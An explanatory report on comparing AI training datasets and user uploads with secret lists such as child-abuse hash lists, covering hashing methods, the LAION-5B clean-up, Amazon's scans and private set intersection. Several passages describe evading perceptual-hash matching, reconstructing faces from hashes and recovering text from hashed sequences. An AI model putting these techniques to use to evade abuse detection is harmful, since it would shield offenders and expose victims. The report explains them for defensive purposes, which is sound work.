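# Checking AI training data and inputs against secret lists

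## Checking data against a list that must stay secret

Developers train AI systems on billions of files, mostly gathered from the public web, some of which they cannot lawfully or safely use. To find those files, a developer has to compare its collection with a list of forbidden or sensitive items. Often neither the developer nor the list's holder will show the other what it has. Methods from cryptography and secure hardware let them make the comparison anyway. Engineers have also used these methods for other jobs, such as telling a person whether their password appears in a database of leaked passwords without collecting the password.

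A developer that has scraped several billion images may want to know whether any of them show the sexual abuse of a child. A hotline such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images and gets them removed, could tell it. The IWF had fingerprints of 3,224,085 criminal images and videos at the end of 2025, according to its *All-time hash data*. A fingerprint is a short value computed from a file, and fingerprints can be compared instead of the files themselves. The hotline cannot hand out the images and does not publish the fingerprints, while the developer treats its dataset as a trade secret and will not send a copy to a charity. From here on, the hotline is called the list holder, its set of fingerprints the protected list, and the developer the dataset holder.

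Today such checks rely on trust. The IWF licenses its list to member companies, 54 of which subscribed in 2025. Licensees must report how they store and deploy the list through a form called the *Hash List Global Deployment Audit*. Each company then scans its own data and announces the result. In the largest known case, Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web against a database of known abuse material in 2025, before training its models. It flagged 1,098,047 items and reported them all to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376, or about four in a thousand, and Amazon retracted the rest as false positives.

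All of those figures come from Amazon, and for months outsiders could not tell what the reports meant. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, first concluded that every report was a hit on known abuse material, then revised that conclusion in an update. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, she writes that NCMEC told her Amazon's reports contained neither the file in question nor its hash value. Some of this was bad reporting, which cryptography would not have fixed. But it illustrates the problem with checking by trust, in which the list holder lends out its list and gets back a number it cannot check.

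### Known child sexual abuse material

The list of fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images is the most developed of the protected lists. Hotlines compile it by hand. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) gets its entries from public reports, its analysts' own searches and the UK Home Office's Child Abuse Image Database. A human assessor grades every image before its fingerprint goes on the list. In 2025 the assessors looked at 514,831 images and videos and added 317,101 new ones to the list.

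If the list leaked, someone who trades in these images could use it to tell which files companies would detect and which they would miss, or could alter a file until it no longer matched. IWF notes that some of the Home Office images have never appeared online. A leaked entry might therefore show an offender that the police have a file he believed to be private. These risks would explain the licence, and also the further arrangement for safety-technology firms that want to compute fingerprints of their own design. According to IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*, these firms do so inside a secure environment and never receive the pictures.

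Current rules cover the sharing of such images much better than they cover training on them. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom writes codes of practice under the Online Safety Act, which already recommended hash matching, the comparison of uploads with a list of fingerprints. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, widened the range of services that should do this, made clear that they include pornographic sites with user uploads, and added terrorism content. Certain services should also use tools that detect abuse images nobody has identified before. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that this last measure applies to large platforms, and only to what users share publicly, and that the rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. According to a UK government memorandum on the codes, a provider that follows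 every relevant measure counts as having complied, but it may take other steps if it can show that they work as well. The codes concern online services and their users, not scraped datasets on a developer's own servers.

In the United States, online platforms and cloud providers must report suspected abuse material when they come across it, but federal law does not require them to look for it. The U.S. Senate's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting such material in scraped datasets. It would also protect developers who follow the framework from lawsuits over the scanning, unless they act recklessly or worse. This protection matters because a developer that looks for illegal images may well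 find some, and then has a record of them. The bill went to committee the day it was introduced in July 2025, and LegiList's tracker page, *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, lists nothing after that.

So developers scan by choice. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they check training data and have reported what they found. Meta and Anthropic said that they also check, and Anthropic said that it had reported nothing from its training data. The article, published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), also quotes a data scientist at Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection tools, who said that requests for help with cleaning datasets had risen markedly over the past year. Builders of public datasets have the same problem, as the clean-up of LAION-5B, a huge open collection of image links, showed.

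### Hazardous biological data

Governments publish the names of the dangerous pathogens they control, and anyone can download the genomes of most of them. Specialists would rather keep finer details secret, such as which stretches of a sequence cause harm or which mutations would help a virus spread. A list of these details would show an attacker what to look for, so it can be more dangerous than most of the data it would be checked against. This is rarely true of a list of image fingerprints.

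This field has no established body like the IWF to compile hazards for AI developers to check against. The closest equivalents are the databases that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. One screening system, SecureDNA, keeps its list hidden. Developers of biological models have mostly decided for themselves what to exclude. Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes from across the tree of life but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Excluding such a broad category requires no secret list, but it also discards a great deal of harmless data.

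Biosecurity researchers have proposed keeping most biological data open but letting only vetted users access the small part that links a pathogen's sequence to how it spreads or how much harm it does. These proposals concern access, and no general legal duty to compare a training set with a list of biological hazards seems to exist yet in the United States or Europe. If controlled access is introduced, whoever keeps the restricted data will want to find out whether any of it is in someone else's training set without disclosing the data.

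### Faces and other biometrics

Nobody keeps a general list of people who do not want their faces in training data. If such a list existed, people would enrol and the list holder would store a template of each face, which is the string of numbers that recognition software uses to tell faces apart. Keeping the list secret would be very important, because people cannot change their faces after a leak the way they can change a password. Merely being on the list might also reveal something private, for example if it were a list of abuse survivors.

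Article 5(1)(e) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply: someone places such a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it; the aim is to create or expand a facial recognition database; the tool scrapes without targeting; and the images come from the internet or CCTV. The ban doesn't cover scraping for specific individuals, scraping voices, or scraping faces without AI. It also doesn't cover the case that matters most here, harvesting faces to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people. The law firm Freshfields reads the exemption as covering databases for training and testing generally, provided that nobody identifies the people in the images.

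Data protection law still applies to those pictures, and breaches can bring large fines. In 2022 the Italian and French authorities each fined Clearview AI, an American company that scraped faces for a search engine, €20 million, and in 2024 the Dutch authority fined it €30 million. In March 2026 the European Parliament reportedly reached a political agreement to add a ban on nonconsensual sexual deepfakes to the Act. Neither data protection law nor the planned ban requires a developer to compare its images with a list of protected faces.

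The comparison itself might get a developer into trouble. To look for listed faces in a scraped collection, the developer would have to compute a template for every face in it and arrange the templates for searching. The European Commission's guidelines define a database as any collection organised for rapid search by a computer, even a temporary one, and it is enough that the database *can* be used for facial recognition. A well-meant check done this way comes close to that description. It is unclear whether a regulator would agree, but the possibility is a reason to prefer methods in which nobody ever holds a searchable set of templates.

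Intimate images shared without consent are an easier case, because the person depicted usually has the file. StopNCII, a service for victims, keeps a database of fingerprints of such images, and Ofcom recommends that online services match uploads against such a database. This will not catch a new picture of the same person, because the database covers only particular pictures.

### Copyrighted works

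For copyright, the positions are nearly reversed. Authors, publishers and record companies compile their own catalogues, and the titles in them are rarely secret. They may be unwilling to hand over the works themselves, particularly unpublished or paywalled ones. But everybody wants to see the dataset, and developers will not show it.

A match with a copyrighted book is also weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a match with an image of child abuse. Such an image is illegal wherever it turns up, but Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, reports that American courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted books is fair use. For the rightsholder, a confirmed match is the start of a negotiation or a lawsuit. This gives developers a reason to avoid the check that they do not have with abuse images, which weakens any scheme that relies on their goodwill.

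The law so far requires developers only to describe their training data. Under Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, partly to help rightsholders enforce their rights. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". California has required something similar since 1 January 2026. According to Mondaq's summary, its law AB 2013 makes developers of public generative systems post a high-level account of their data, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted material. A novelist can learn from such a summary that a developer scraped the web or bought a collection of books, but generally not whether her novel was included.

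Two federal bills would go further. The TRAIN Act would let creators who suspect that a developer used their work demand the relevant records, and the developer would have to respond. JD Supra's *Prompting Protection* calls this mechanism reactive, since the suspicion has to come first, and notes that the bill involves no routine public disclosure. The CLEAR Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced on 10 February 2026, puts the burden on the developer. The U.S. Senate's *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026), the text of the bill, provides for a notice to the Register of Copyrights about the copyrighted works used to build a generative model. According to Snell & Wilmer's *Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners* (2026), this duty would apply to anyone who uses a training dataset in connection with training or releasing such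 a model. Neither bill had become law by late November 2026. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January.

Both bills rely on disclosure, either to one creator or to a public office. Private checking would be a middle course, in which a rightsholder learns whether specified works are in the dataset but nothing about the rest of it. The bills' sponsors may not think that is enough. A creator could not learn from a match alone how a company obtained a book or what else it took.

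### Before training and during use

A developer can scan a dataset against a protected list before training, as Amazon did. It can also check what users put into the finished system. Amazon's Bedrock, a service through which business customers use various AI models, automatically detects, rejects and reports known abuse images.

Scanning training data and checking user inputs place different demands on a method. A scan before training covers billions of files, but nobody is waiting for the result, and matching files can be deleted. An input check handles one file at a time while a user waits, so a method that takes even a few seconds may be too slow. It also involves a third party with secrets, the user, and lets anyone probe the list by repeatedly submitting altered files and seeing which get through. Neither check replaces the other, because a user can still upload an abuse image to a model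 trained on clean data and ask for changes to it, and filtering uploads doesn't remove what a model has already learned.

Confusing the two has led people to misread the number of reports. NCMEC's reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI", and companies have ticked it for matches in training data, for known images that users uploaded with a prompt, for text requests and for newly generated pictures. Of the 485,000 such reports in the first half of 2025, 380,000 came from Amazon's scans of training data. The total was presented in the press and in a Senate press release as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn calculates that at least 78% of the reports involved no AI-generated image at all.

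### What a perfect check would return

Cryptographers judge a protocol's privacy against an imaginary, perfectly honest go-between who takes both parties' data, compares the two sets, announces an agreed answer and then forgets everything. A protocol is private if each party learns no more from it than the go-between would have told them.

Private set intersection (PSI) is the best-known way to check data against a secret list without a go-between. It lets two parties find the items their sets share while learning nothing else about each other's sets, except usually their size. In an example from NIST's *Private Set Intersection (PSI) and other Private Set Operations (PSO)*, Alice holds the letters p, r, i, v, a, t and e, and Bob holds s, e, c, r and t. Alice learns that they share r, t and e, but not that Bob also has s and c.

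The parties must decide beforehand whether the check will reveal the matching items, only the number of matches, or only whether there are any. They must also decide who receives the result, since a protocol can give it to one side alone. A developer cleaning its data needs the matching items so that it can delete them. A regulator might need only a yes or no, and a hotline measuring how common the problem is could use a count. A less detailed answer always reveals less, but it can also be useless. If Amazon had received only a count, it would have known that there were 1,098,047 matches but had no way to discover that nearly all were false.

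A protocol's protection depends on how the parties behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more from the messages it sees. A malicious party may also deviate from it, for instance by sending malformed messages designed to make the other side reveal its data. Protecting against malicious parties takes more computation, and it still can't stop a party from withholding data. Even a perfect go-between can compare only what people give him, so a developer that leaves out its worst files gets a clean result.

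### Four separate questions

That last difficulty is why "has this model's training data been checked?" is really several questions, which need different tools.

**Does an item match?** Fingerprints and private set intersection (PSI) can answer this. A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays the same or close when someone resizes, recompresses or slightly edits an image. It catches far more, but it also produces false matches when the operator sets a loose matching threshold. Amazon said it had deliberately set an over-inclusive one.

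Amazon's account does not make clear whether the check covered the whole dataset. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) described scanning "non-proprietary, public web data", and a spokesperson had said that about 99.97% of the reports came from such data. Outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly the company scanned its other sources. A commitment would help. This is a published value that fixes a dataset or a model without revealing it, so that the owner cannot swap in another one later. NIST describes a version of private set intersection (PSI) with committed inputs, in which a party proves that it is using the same set as in an earlier exchange.

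A commitment alone only binds the developer to a particular dataset. To prove something about the data while keeping them hidden, the developer needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the developer could prove that no item on a given list occurs in the committed dataset. Checking such a proof typically takes much less work than redoing the computation behind it, although producing one can take a very large amount of computation. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people often call proofs "zero-knowledge" when they are merely short, and a short proof need not hide anything.

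A company could commit to a dataset, prove that it contains nothing on the secret list, and then train its model on a different one. Ruling this out requires evidence about the training run itself. One possible source is a secure enclave, a part of a processor that runs code on data the processor's operator cannot read and reports which code it ran. An enclave can be much faster than a cryptographic proof, but it requires trusting the chip's maker and the hardware's resistance to attack. A few pilot audits have tried enclaves on AI systems.

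Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check that a list contains what its holder says it contains. The IWF has human assessors and a separate quality-assurance team, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but a company that loads the list sees only strings of characters. If someone added the fingerprint of a political cartoon, the company would find out only when the cartoon matched one of its files and somebody looked at the match. If the protocol also hid the list from the company and returned only a count of matches, the company might never find out.

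## Turning files into fingerprints that can be compared

The fingerprinting method determines which copies a check against a protected list can find and how many harmless files it will flag. Cryptography added later can hide the comparison, but the check will still miss any copy whose fingerprint doesn't match.

### Exact copies

A cryptographic hash function reads every byte of a file and returns a number of fixed length. MD5, an old function that hotlines still use, returns 128 bits whether the file is a thumbnail or a feature film. Identical files always get the same value. If one pixel changes, about half of the output bits flip, with no usable pattern.

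The check is quick. The developer hashes each file and looks the result up in an index of listed hashes, and a lookup takes about as long for a list of ten million entries as for a list of ten. Accidental matches are very unlikely. Comparing 5.5 billion images with 16 million hashes makes about 9 × 10^16 pairs, but there are 3.4 × 10^38 possible MD5 values, so the odds of a chance match are below one in 10^21. People can deliberately build two different files with the same MD5 hash, but there is no known practical way to do this with newer functions such as SHA-256.

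Exact hashes can't match a picture to an altered copy. Websites routinely resize and recompress uploaded pictures, which gives each copy a new hash. A web address can also be hashed, but this finds only the same link, not the same picture at another address.

### Altered images

Perceptual hashes are built to survive changes such as recompression. The simplest of them, aHash, shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 pixels, discards the colour, works out the average brightness, and writes a 1 for every pixel brighter than the average and a 0 for every other pixel. The resulting 64 bits describe roughly where the picture is light and dark, and recompression barely affects them.

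The hashes in serious use are longer and more refined. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, produces a grid of values between 0 and 255. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, produces 256 bits. To compare two such hashes, the software counts the positions at which they differ. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, write the difference between images x and y, for a hash of k bits, as

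δ(x, y) = (1/k) × Σ |hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y)|

and count the images as similar if δ is below a chosen threshold. Two PDQ hashes that differ in 20 of their 256 bits have a difference of 0.08. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.12, they match. If they differ in 40 bits, the difference is 0.16 and they don't.

The mathematics doesn't determine where to set the threshold. A looser threshold catches more altered copies, but it also matches more unrelated pictures that have light and dark areas in similar places. Even a loose threshold can miss a small crop or a picture pasted into a larger one. People can also deliberately alter an image so that it no longer matches, or change a harmless image so that it does. Researchers have demonstrated both attacks against PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash, a perceptual hash from Apple.

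### Passages of text

A novel in a training set rarely matches the publisher's file exactly. It may be a scan with errors or a few pages quoted on a blog. Developers therefore cut texts into short overlapping sequences, usually of tokens (words or parts of words), and count how many sequences two texts share.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company tried to keep test questions out of the training data, because a model that has seen the answers gets an inflated score. It indexed every distinct sequence of 13 tokens in each test sample and removed any training document that contained at least 30% of a sample's sequences. For example, a passage of 112 tokens has 100 such sequences, since one starts at each of the first 100 tokens. A web page that quotes 42 tokens of the passage in a row contains 30 of those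 sequences and is removed, while a page that quotes 41 contains only 29 and is kept.

The percentage is a share of the sample, not of the document. If a 100,000-token novel contains the whole 112-token passage, the match is 100% by Reflection AI's measure. A measure of overall resemblance would not detect the passage, because it makes up only about a thousandth of the novel.

Reflection AI did use overall resemblance to remove duplicate documents from its own data, in three stages. It deleted exact copies by hash, used MinHash to find likely duplicates with little computation, then compared those token by token. MinHash applies a hash function to every sequence in a document, keeps only the smallest result, and repeats this with many different functions. For any one function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest result equals the number of sequences they share divided by the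 number of distinct sequences in the two together. The proportion of functions that give matching results therefore estimates the overlap, and the computer needs only a short signature for each document. Reflection AI accepted some false positives in exchange for speed, which is reasonable when a mistake removes one web page but would be less reasonable if each match led to a legal claim.

Short items also cause false matches. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into training data to study what models memorise, but first they had to remove any copies already there. They removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total, and found by hand that nearly all the matches were genuine. But they gave up on some texts because they were so short that they would have matched many unrelated documents. A list of names or single sentences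 would have the same problem.

Paraphrase is harder to detect. Changing one token alters up to 13 sequences, so a reworded passage may share none with the original. This matters to copyright holders because, as Wei and colleagues note, copyright can protect more of a work than its literal words, though it does not protect facts.

### Similar meaning

Embeddings partly close that gap. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text or an image. The network is trained to give items with similar content similar numbers, so a paraphrase's embedding should be close to the original's even when the two texts share few words. Face templates work similarly.

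Reflection AI looked for disguised copies of test problems among its programming exercises by using embeddings to flag possible paraphrases. A language model then helped judge whether the solution to a flagged exercise would also solve the test problem after purely mechanical changes.

The second step is necessary because nearby embeddings show only that two things are alike, not that one was copied from the other. Two news reports of the same football match will have nearby embeddings even if neither journalist copied the other. Embeddings also depend on the network that produces them, so both parties must use the same one. A similarity score that works well for photographs of people may be useless for diagrams. Embeddings are good for finding candidates that another method, or a person, can then check.

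### The LAION-5B study

The best-documented check of a training set examined LAION-5B and used nearly all of these methods. LAION, a German non-profit, had published the dataset as a file of about 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, with captions and some computed data about each image. Anyone who wanted the images had to download them from the links. Developers trained early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on parts of the dataset.

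People had suspected for some time that the links included child abuse images. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), somebody flagged one entry to the hosting site Hugging Face in August 2022 and waited seven months for an answer. Nobody had measured the problem, partly because American researchers are not allowed to search for such images. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found a way to measure it without viewing any, and published the results in December 2023. The abstract of his paper, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), lists four techniques: perceptual hashes, cryptographic hashes, nearest-neighbour searches and machine-learning classifiers.

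Thiel described how he checked the dataset in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The dataset came with a score for how likely each image was to be "unsafe". Thiel submitted the links with the highest scores to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetched each image and compared it with known abuse material. The service accepted about five queries a second by default. At that rate, checking the full dataset would have taken 37 years, so he had to choose which links to check.

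He passed the matching links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff may lawfully view such images, and they removed the false matches. He then used the dataset's embeddings to find the nearest neighbours of each confirmed image. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that 27 PhotoDNA matches in one segment led to 2,773 candidates. He ran these candidates through PhotoDNA. He also used a classifier from Thorn to look for uncatalogued abuse images, and C3P examined its top results. Finally, Thiel compared exact hashes in the dataset's records with a list from NCMEC.

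404 Media reports that the study found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside bodies had validated 1,008. According to the study, this is a significant undercount. Hash lists are incomplete, classifiers make errors, and about 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, so PhotoDNA could not check those images. He told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number might be two to five times what he found.

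### The clean-up

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and spent the next eight months cleaning it. By luck, it already had hashes of all the images, which it had computed in early 2023 to stop anyone from slipping altered pictures into the collection. The hashes gave it an advantage over Thiel because it could check images without opening any links, including images that had since vanished from the web.

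According to LAION (2024), the hotlines supplied the lists, with 2.2 million hashes from the IWF and 14 million from C3P. Most were MD5 hashes of images, and some were hashes of links. C3P's list matched 1,129 entries in the dataset and the IWF's matched 18. Thiel supplied another 3,114 hashes, which matched 1,714 entries. LAION removed 2,236 links in all, including the 1,008 that the Stanford study had confirmed. The matches add up to 2,861, so the lists evidently overlapped.

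The overlap shows how much the results depended on the method. The two hotlines' lists can account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, so at least 1,089, nearly half, must have come from Thiel's list alone, although it was about five thousand times shorter. Some of the difference arose because he also used NCMEC's hashes. But PhotoDNA had also let him find altered copies, which an MD5 search cannot do.

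LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to abuse material known to the two hotlines, and says this refutes claims of many thousands. LAION is probably right that most of these links no longer worked. But the figure is closer to a lower bound on the number of abuse images in the original collection, because the MD5 check would have missed any known image that a website had recompressed and any image the hotlines had never seen.

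Publishing the cleaned version created another problem, because anyone with an old copy could compare the two and use the missing entries as a directory of abuse images. Thiel had seen no good way to prevent this and concluded that the dataset needed substantial reworking. LAION responded by also deleting entries with a high "unsafe" score and suspicious keywords, about 65 million in the less strict of two new versions. The 2,236 links were about one in 29,000 of those deletions. People with old copies can delete everything on the combined list without learning which entries were illegal.

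The hotlines sent LAION, an outside organisation, over 16 million hashes and trusted it not to leak them. Everyone else has to trust that LAION ran the comparison properly, since nobody can repeat it without the lists. This was also an easy case because the dataset was public, so Thiel could examine it without asking permission. He would have needed permission to examine a commercial developer's training data.

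### Later finds

In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) examined NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train software to detect nudity. By matching images and then reviewing them by hand, C3P found nearly 680 known or suspected abusive images of minors, according to its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. That is about one image in a thousand, compared with one in 2.6 million for the links removed from LAION-5B. The higher rate is unsurprising because NudeNet draws partly on pornography sites. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019, and C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited it, or used it or a classifier trained on it. C3P did not look for abuse images that it had not seen before.

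Amazon's 2025 scans were far larger and used a deliberately loose threshold. Amazon's report gives neither the threshold nor the name of the hash. According to The Star, a spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the company had not used Thorn's technology for these scans. Amazon's photo storage service does use Thorn's tool, and human reviewers verify the matches. Matches in the training data were reviewed only after the reports had gone to NCMEC.

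A loose threshold made sense for deleting files, since losing about a million out of billions can hardly have harmed Amazon's models. It made less sense for reporting files to NCMEC, which has to treat reports as possible crimes. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, Amazon's reports included no actionable information about offenders or victims. Amazon later gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images, and says it has since improved its detection to reduce false positives. It could have used a loose threshold for deletion and a strict one, or a human reviewer, for reporting.

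NCMEC counts more than 12,000 reports in 2025 from companies other than Amazon that said they had identified abuse material in training data. In January 2026, one of its officials described the volumes from these other companies as "really small", which is perhaps fair in comparison with Amazon's million.

### How many matches are false

The most quoted error rate for a perceptual hash comes from Apple (2021). The company was planning to scan photos bound for its iCloud service, a plan it later abandoned. It ran 100 million photographs that were not abuse images through NeuralHash and compared them with a list made from NCMEC's collection. Human inspection confirmed three false matches. For a dataset the size of the cleaned LAION-5B, that gives

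5.5 billion × 3 / 100 million = 165 false matches.

If such a scan also found 2,236 real matches, false matches would make up about 7% of the flagged items, and a small team could review every item in a day or two.

This estimate applies to one hash, one list and one collection of photographs. Every image is compared with the entire list, so a list twice as long should produce roughly twice as many false matches. The rate may also be different for the logos, charts and screenshots that are common on the web. The estimate is based on only three observed errors, which are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 per 100 million, or between 34 and 480 false matches in 5.5 billion images.

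Apple did not rely on the measured rate either, and planned for a worst case of one in a million. At that rate the same scan would produce 5,500 false matches, and seven in ten flagged images would be harmless. Apple also tested about 500,000 pornographic images, which seem the most likely to be confused with the list, and got no false matches. But that sample is too small to rule out a rate of six in a million, which is 200 times the headline figure.

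False matches can be far more common in practice than in such tests. Amazon scanned "billions" of items and falsely flagged 1,093,671. If "billions" means between two and ten billion, the false-match rate was between one and six in 10,000, thousands of times the rate Apple measured. The most likely reason is Amazon's loose threshold. A developer that reports whether a dataset is clean should therefore also report which hash it used, the threshold and the length of the list, because nobody can interpret the number of matches without them.

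### What a fingerprint gives away

Anyone with a list of cryptographic hashes can test a guess about what is on it by hashing a file and looking for a match. Hotlines often describe hashes as harmless strings of characters that nobody can turn back into a picture, which is true of cryptographic hashes only in the sense that nobody can run the function backwards.

How much a list of hashes reveals depends on how easily its items can be guessed. A graphics card computes billions of MD5 hashes a second, so it can try every ten-digit phone number in seconds, and hashing a list of phone numbers hides almost nothing. Nobody can try every possible image, but anyone with the list can check the images they already have. LAION checked 5.8 billion images this way, learned which public links led to listed material, and deleted those links. Someone else with the same list could use it to find the material.

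LAION suggested that hotlines might release their hashes to the research community if they mixed in vast numbers of irrelevant ones. This would make the list harder to study as a whole, but it would do little against guessing, because anyone who hashed a listed file would still find its hash there.

Hashing protects text less than it seems to. Suppose that a publisher hashes every 13-token sequence in an unpublished manuscript and gives the hashes to a developer. Each sequence shares 12 tokens with the next. If the developer can guess one sequence, say from a standard copyright notice, it can try every possible next token until the new sequence's hash matches one on the list, and then repeat. Beam's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so recovering a book of 100,000 tokens would take at most some 15 billion hashes, which can be computed in seconds. Mixing a secret key into the hashes would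 keep outsiders from doing this, but a developer that can compute the keyed hashes of its own data can also compute them for its guesses.

Perceptual hashes leak information about a picture even to someone who has no guess to test. Similar pictures get similar hashes, so a hash must retain something of what the picture looks like. To see how much, Hawkes and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from a public collection of celebrity faces, computed the hash of each, and drew it as a small grid of black, white or grey squares. They then trained an image-to-image network on the pairs to produce a face from a grid. One part of the network generated faces while another tried to tell them from real ones, and each improved by competing with the other. Training took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. The researchers did this for aHash, PDQ, NeuralHash and PhotoDNA, and tested each model on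 hashes of faces it had not seen.

The reconstructions are imperfect, but they show hair colour and length, face shape and some of the background. The researchers judged that PhotoDNA gave the best results. To measure similarity, they hashed each reconstruction and its original and counted the matching bits. Averaged over three hashes used for this comparison, the match was 75% for aHash, 74% for PhotoDNA, 66% for NeuralHash and 60% for PDQ.

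Those percentages somewhat overstate the attack's success. The hashes of unrelated images agree on about half their bits by chance, and reconstructions from PDQ hashes scored only 55% when PDQ itself was used to measure similarity. The network was also trained only on celebrity portraits, so it could fill in a plausible face where the hash held little information. The team did not test bodies or ordinary scenes. But it used only a thousand images and an old graphics card, and a better-equipped attacker with a current image generator would presumably do better.

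The result matters most for people who report their own pictures. NCMEC's Take It Down service, which uses PDQ, lets people submit hashes of sexual images taken of them before they turned 18, including images that have never appeared online. NCMEC assured users on the service's website that nobody could recreate an image from the hash, which Hawkes and colleagues call "fundamentally wrong". Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice in the second half of 2023 and had received no reply when they published. In 2025 the service received requests covering more than 273,000 images and videos, and NCMEC passes the hashes to the participating platforms. At the end of that year, 78 companies had NCMEC's separate list of confirmed abuse material, with more than 12.1 million hashes.

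Hawkes and colleagues conclude that a perceptual hash deserves almost as much protection as the picture. They recommend private set intersection, which would let a platform find the reported images it already stores without receiving the hashes of the other reported images.

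## Private set intersection for exact matches

Private set intersection (PSI) prevents the unlimited guessing that a plain list of hashes allows. It mixes secret keys into the hashes, so neither party can compute a comparable value without the other's help. The standard protocols test fingerprints only for equality, so they suit cryptographic hashes of files and short sequences of text but can't match perceptual hashes that are similar but not identical.

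### Masking items with secret powers

One of the oldest protocols adapts the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method by which two people can agree on a secret over a line that others can hear. The parties choose a large prime number p and do all their arithmetic modulo p, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by p. Each party turns its items into numbers with the same hash function and picks a secret key. If the dataset holder's key is a and the list holder's is b, the protocol has four steps:

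1. The dataset holder raises each of its hashed items h to the power a and sends the results.
2. The list holder raises each of these to the power b and returns them in the same order.
3. The list holder also raises its own hashed items to the power b and sends them.
4. The dataset holder raises the list holder's values to the power a and compares the two doubly masked sets.

Equal items end up equal because the order of the powers makes no difference:

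(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a modulo p

This example uses arithmetic modulo p = 23, which is far too small for real use. The dataset holder has the hashed items 2 and 3 and the key 3. It sends 2^3 = 8 and 3^3 = 4. The list holder has the hashed items 3 and 13 and the key 5. It raises 8 and 4 to the fifth power and returns 16 and 12, in that order. It also sends its own masked items, 3^5 = 13 and 13^5 = 4. The dataset holder cubes these and gets 12 and 18. The doubly masked sets are {16, 12} and {12, 18}, so one item matches. Because 12 was the second value returned, the dataset holder knows that the match is its second item, 3.

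The number 4 also appeared in both parties' first messages, but only by coincidence. The dataset holder got it from 3 and the list holder from 13. You can't tell whether two items are the same by comparing values masked with different keys.

With such a small prime, anyone could find the keys by trying every possible one. With a prime of 2,048 bits or more, no publicly known method finds them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Finding the key from a number and its masked version is the discrete logarithm problem, and the protocol is safe only while that problem and a closely related one remain hard. Most current systems replace numbers modulo a prime with points on an elliptic curve, which give similar security with much shorter values.

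OpenMined's *Private set intersection with Diffie-Hellman* explains this version with sample code. Only the party that sends first learns the matches, which suits a developer that wants to delete files. The parties can also swap roles, so that the list holder, such as a hotline or a regulator, learns which listed items are in the dataset and the developer learns nothing. If both need the answer, one can tell the other, or they can run the protocol once in each direction.

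Each party also learns the size of the other's set, because each sends one value per item. They can hide the exact size by adding dummy items, but this takes more work.

A dataset holder can still test guesses by entering them as if they were its own files. But every guess now needs a reply from the list holder, which can count the entries and stop replying. This gives little protection if there are few possible items, and OpenMined warns that a malicious participant could then recover the other party's whole set. It also helps less when the dataset is huge, because a developer with five billion files has a legitimate reason to submit five billion entries.

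### Computing a keyed hash blind

With an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF), the list holder can mask its list once for all developers, then help each developer mask its own items in the same way. An OPRF is a keyed hash that two parties compute jointly. The list holder supplies the key, the developer supplies the item to be masked, and neither sees what the other supplied.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deduplication-while-Training*, use a common construction. To get the keyed hash of an item m, the dataset holder hashes it to H(m), picks a random number r and sends H(m)^r. The list holder raises this to its secret key k and returns it. The dataset holder then removes r:

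((H(m)^r)^k)^(1/r) = H(m)^k

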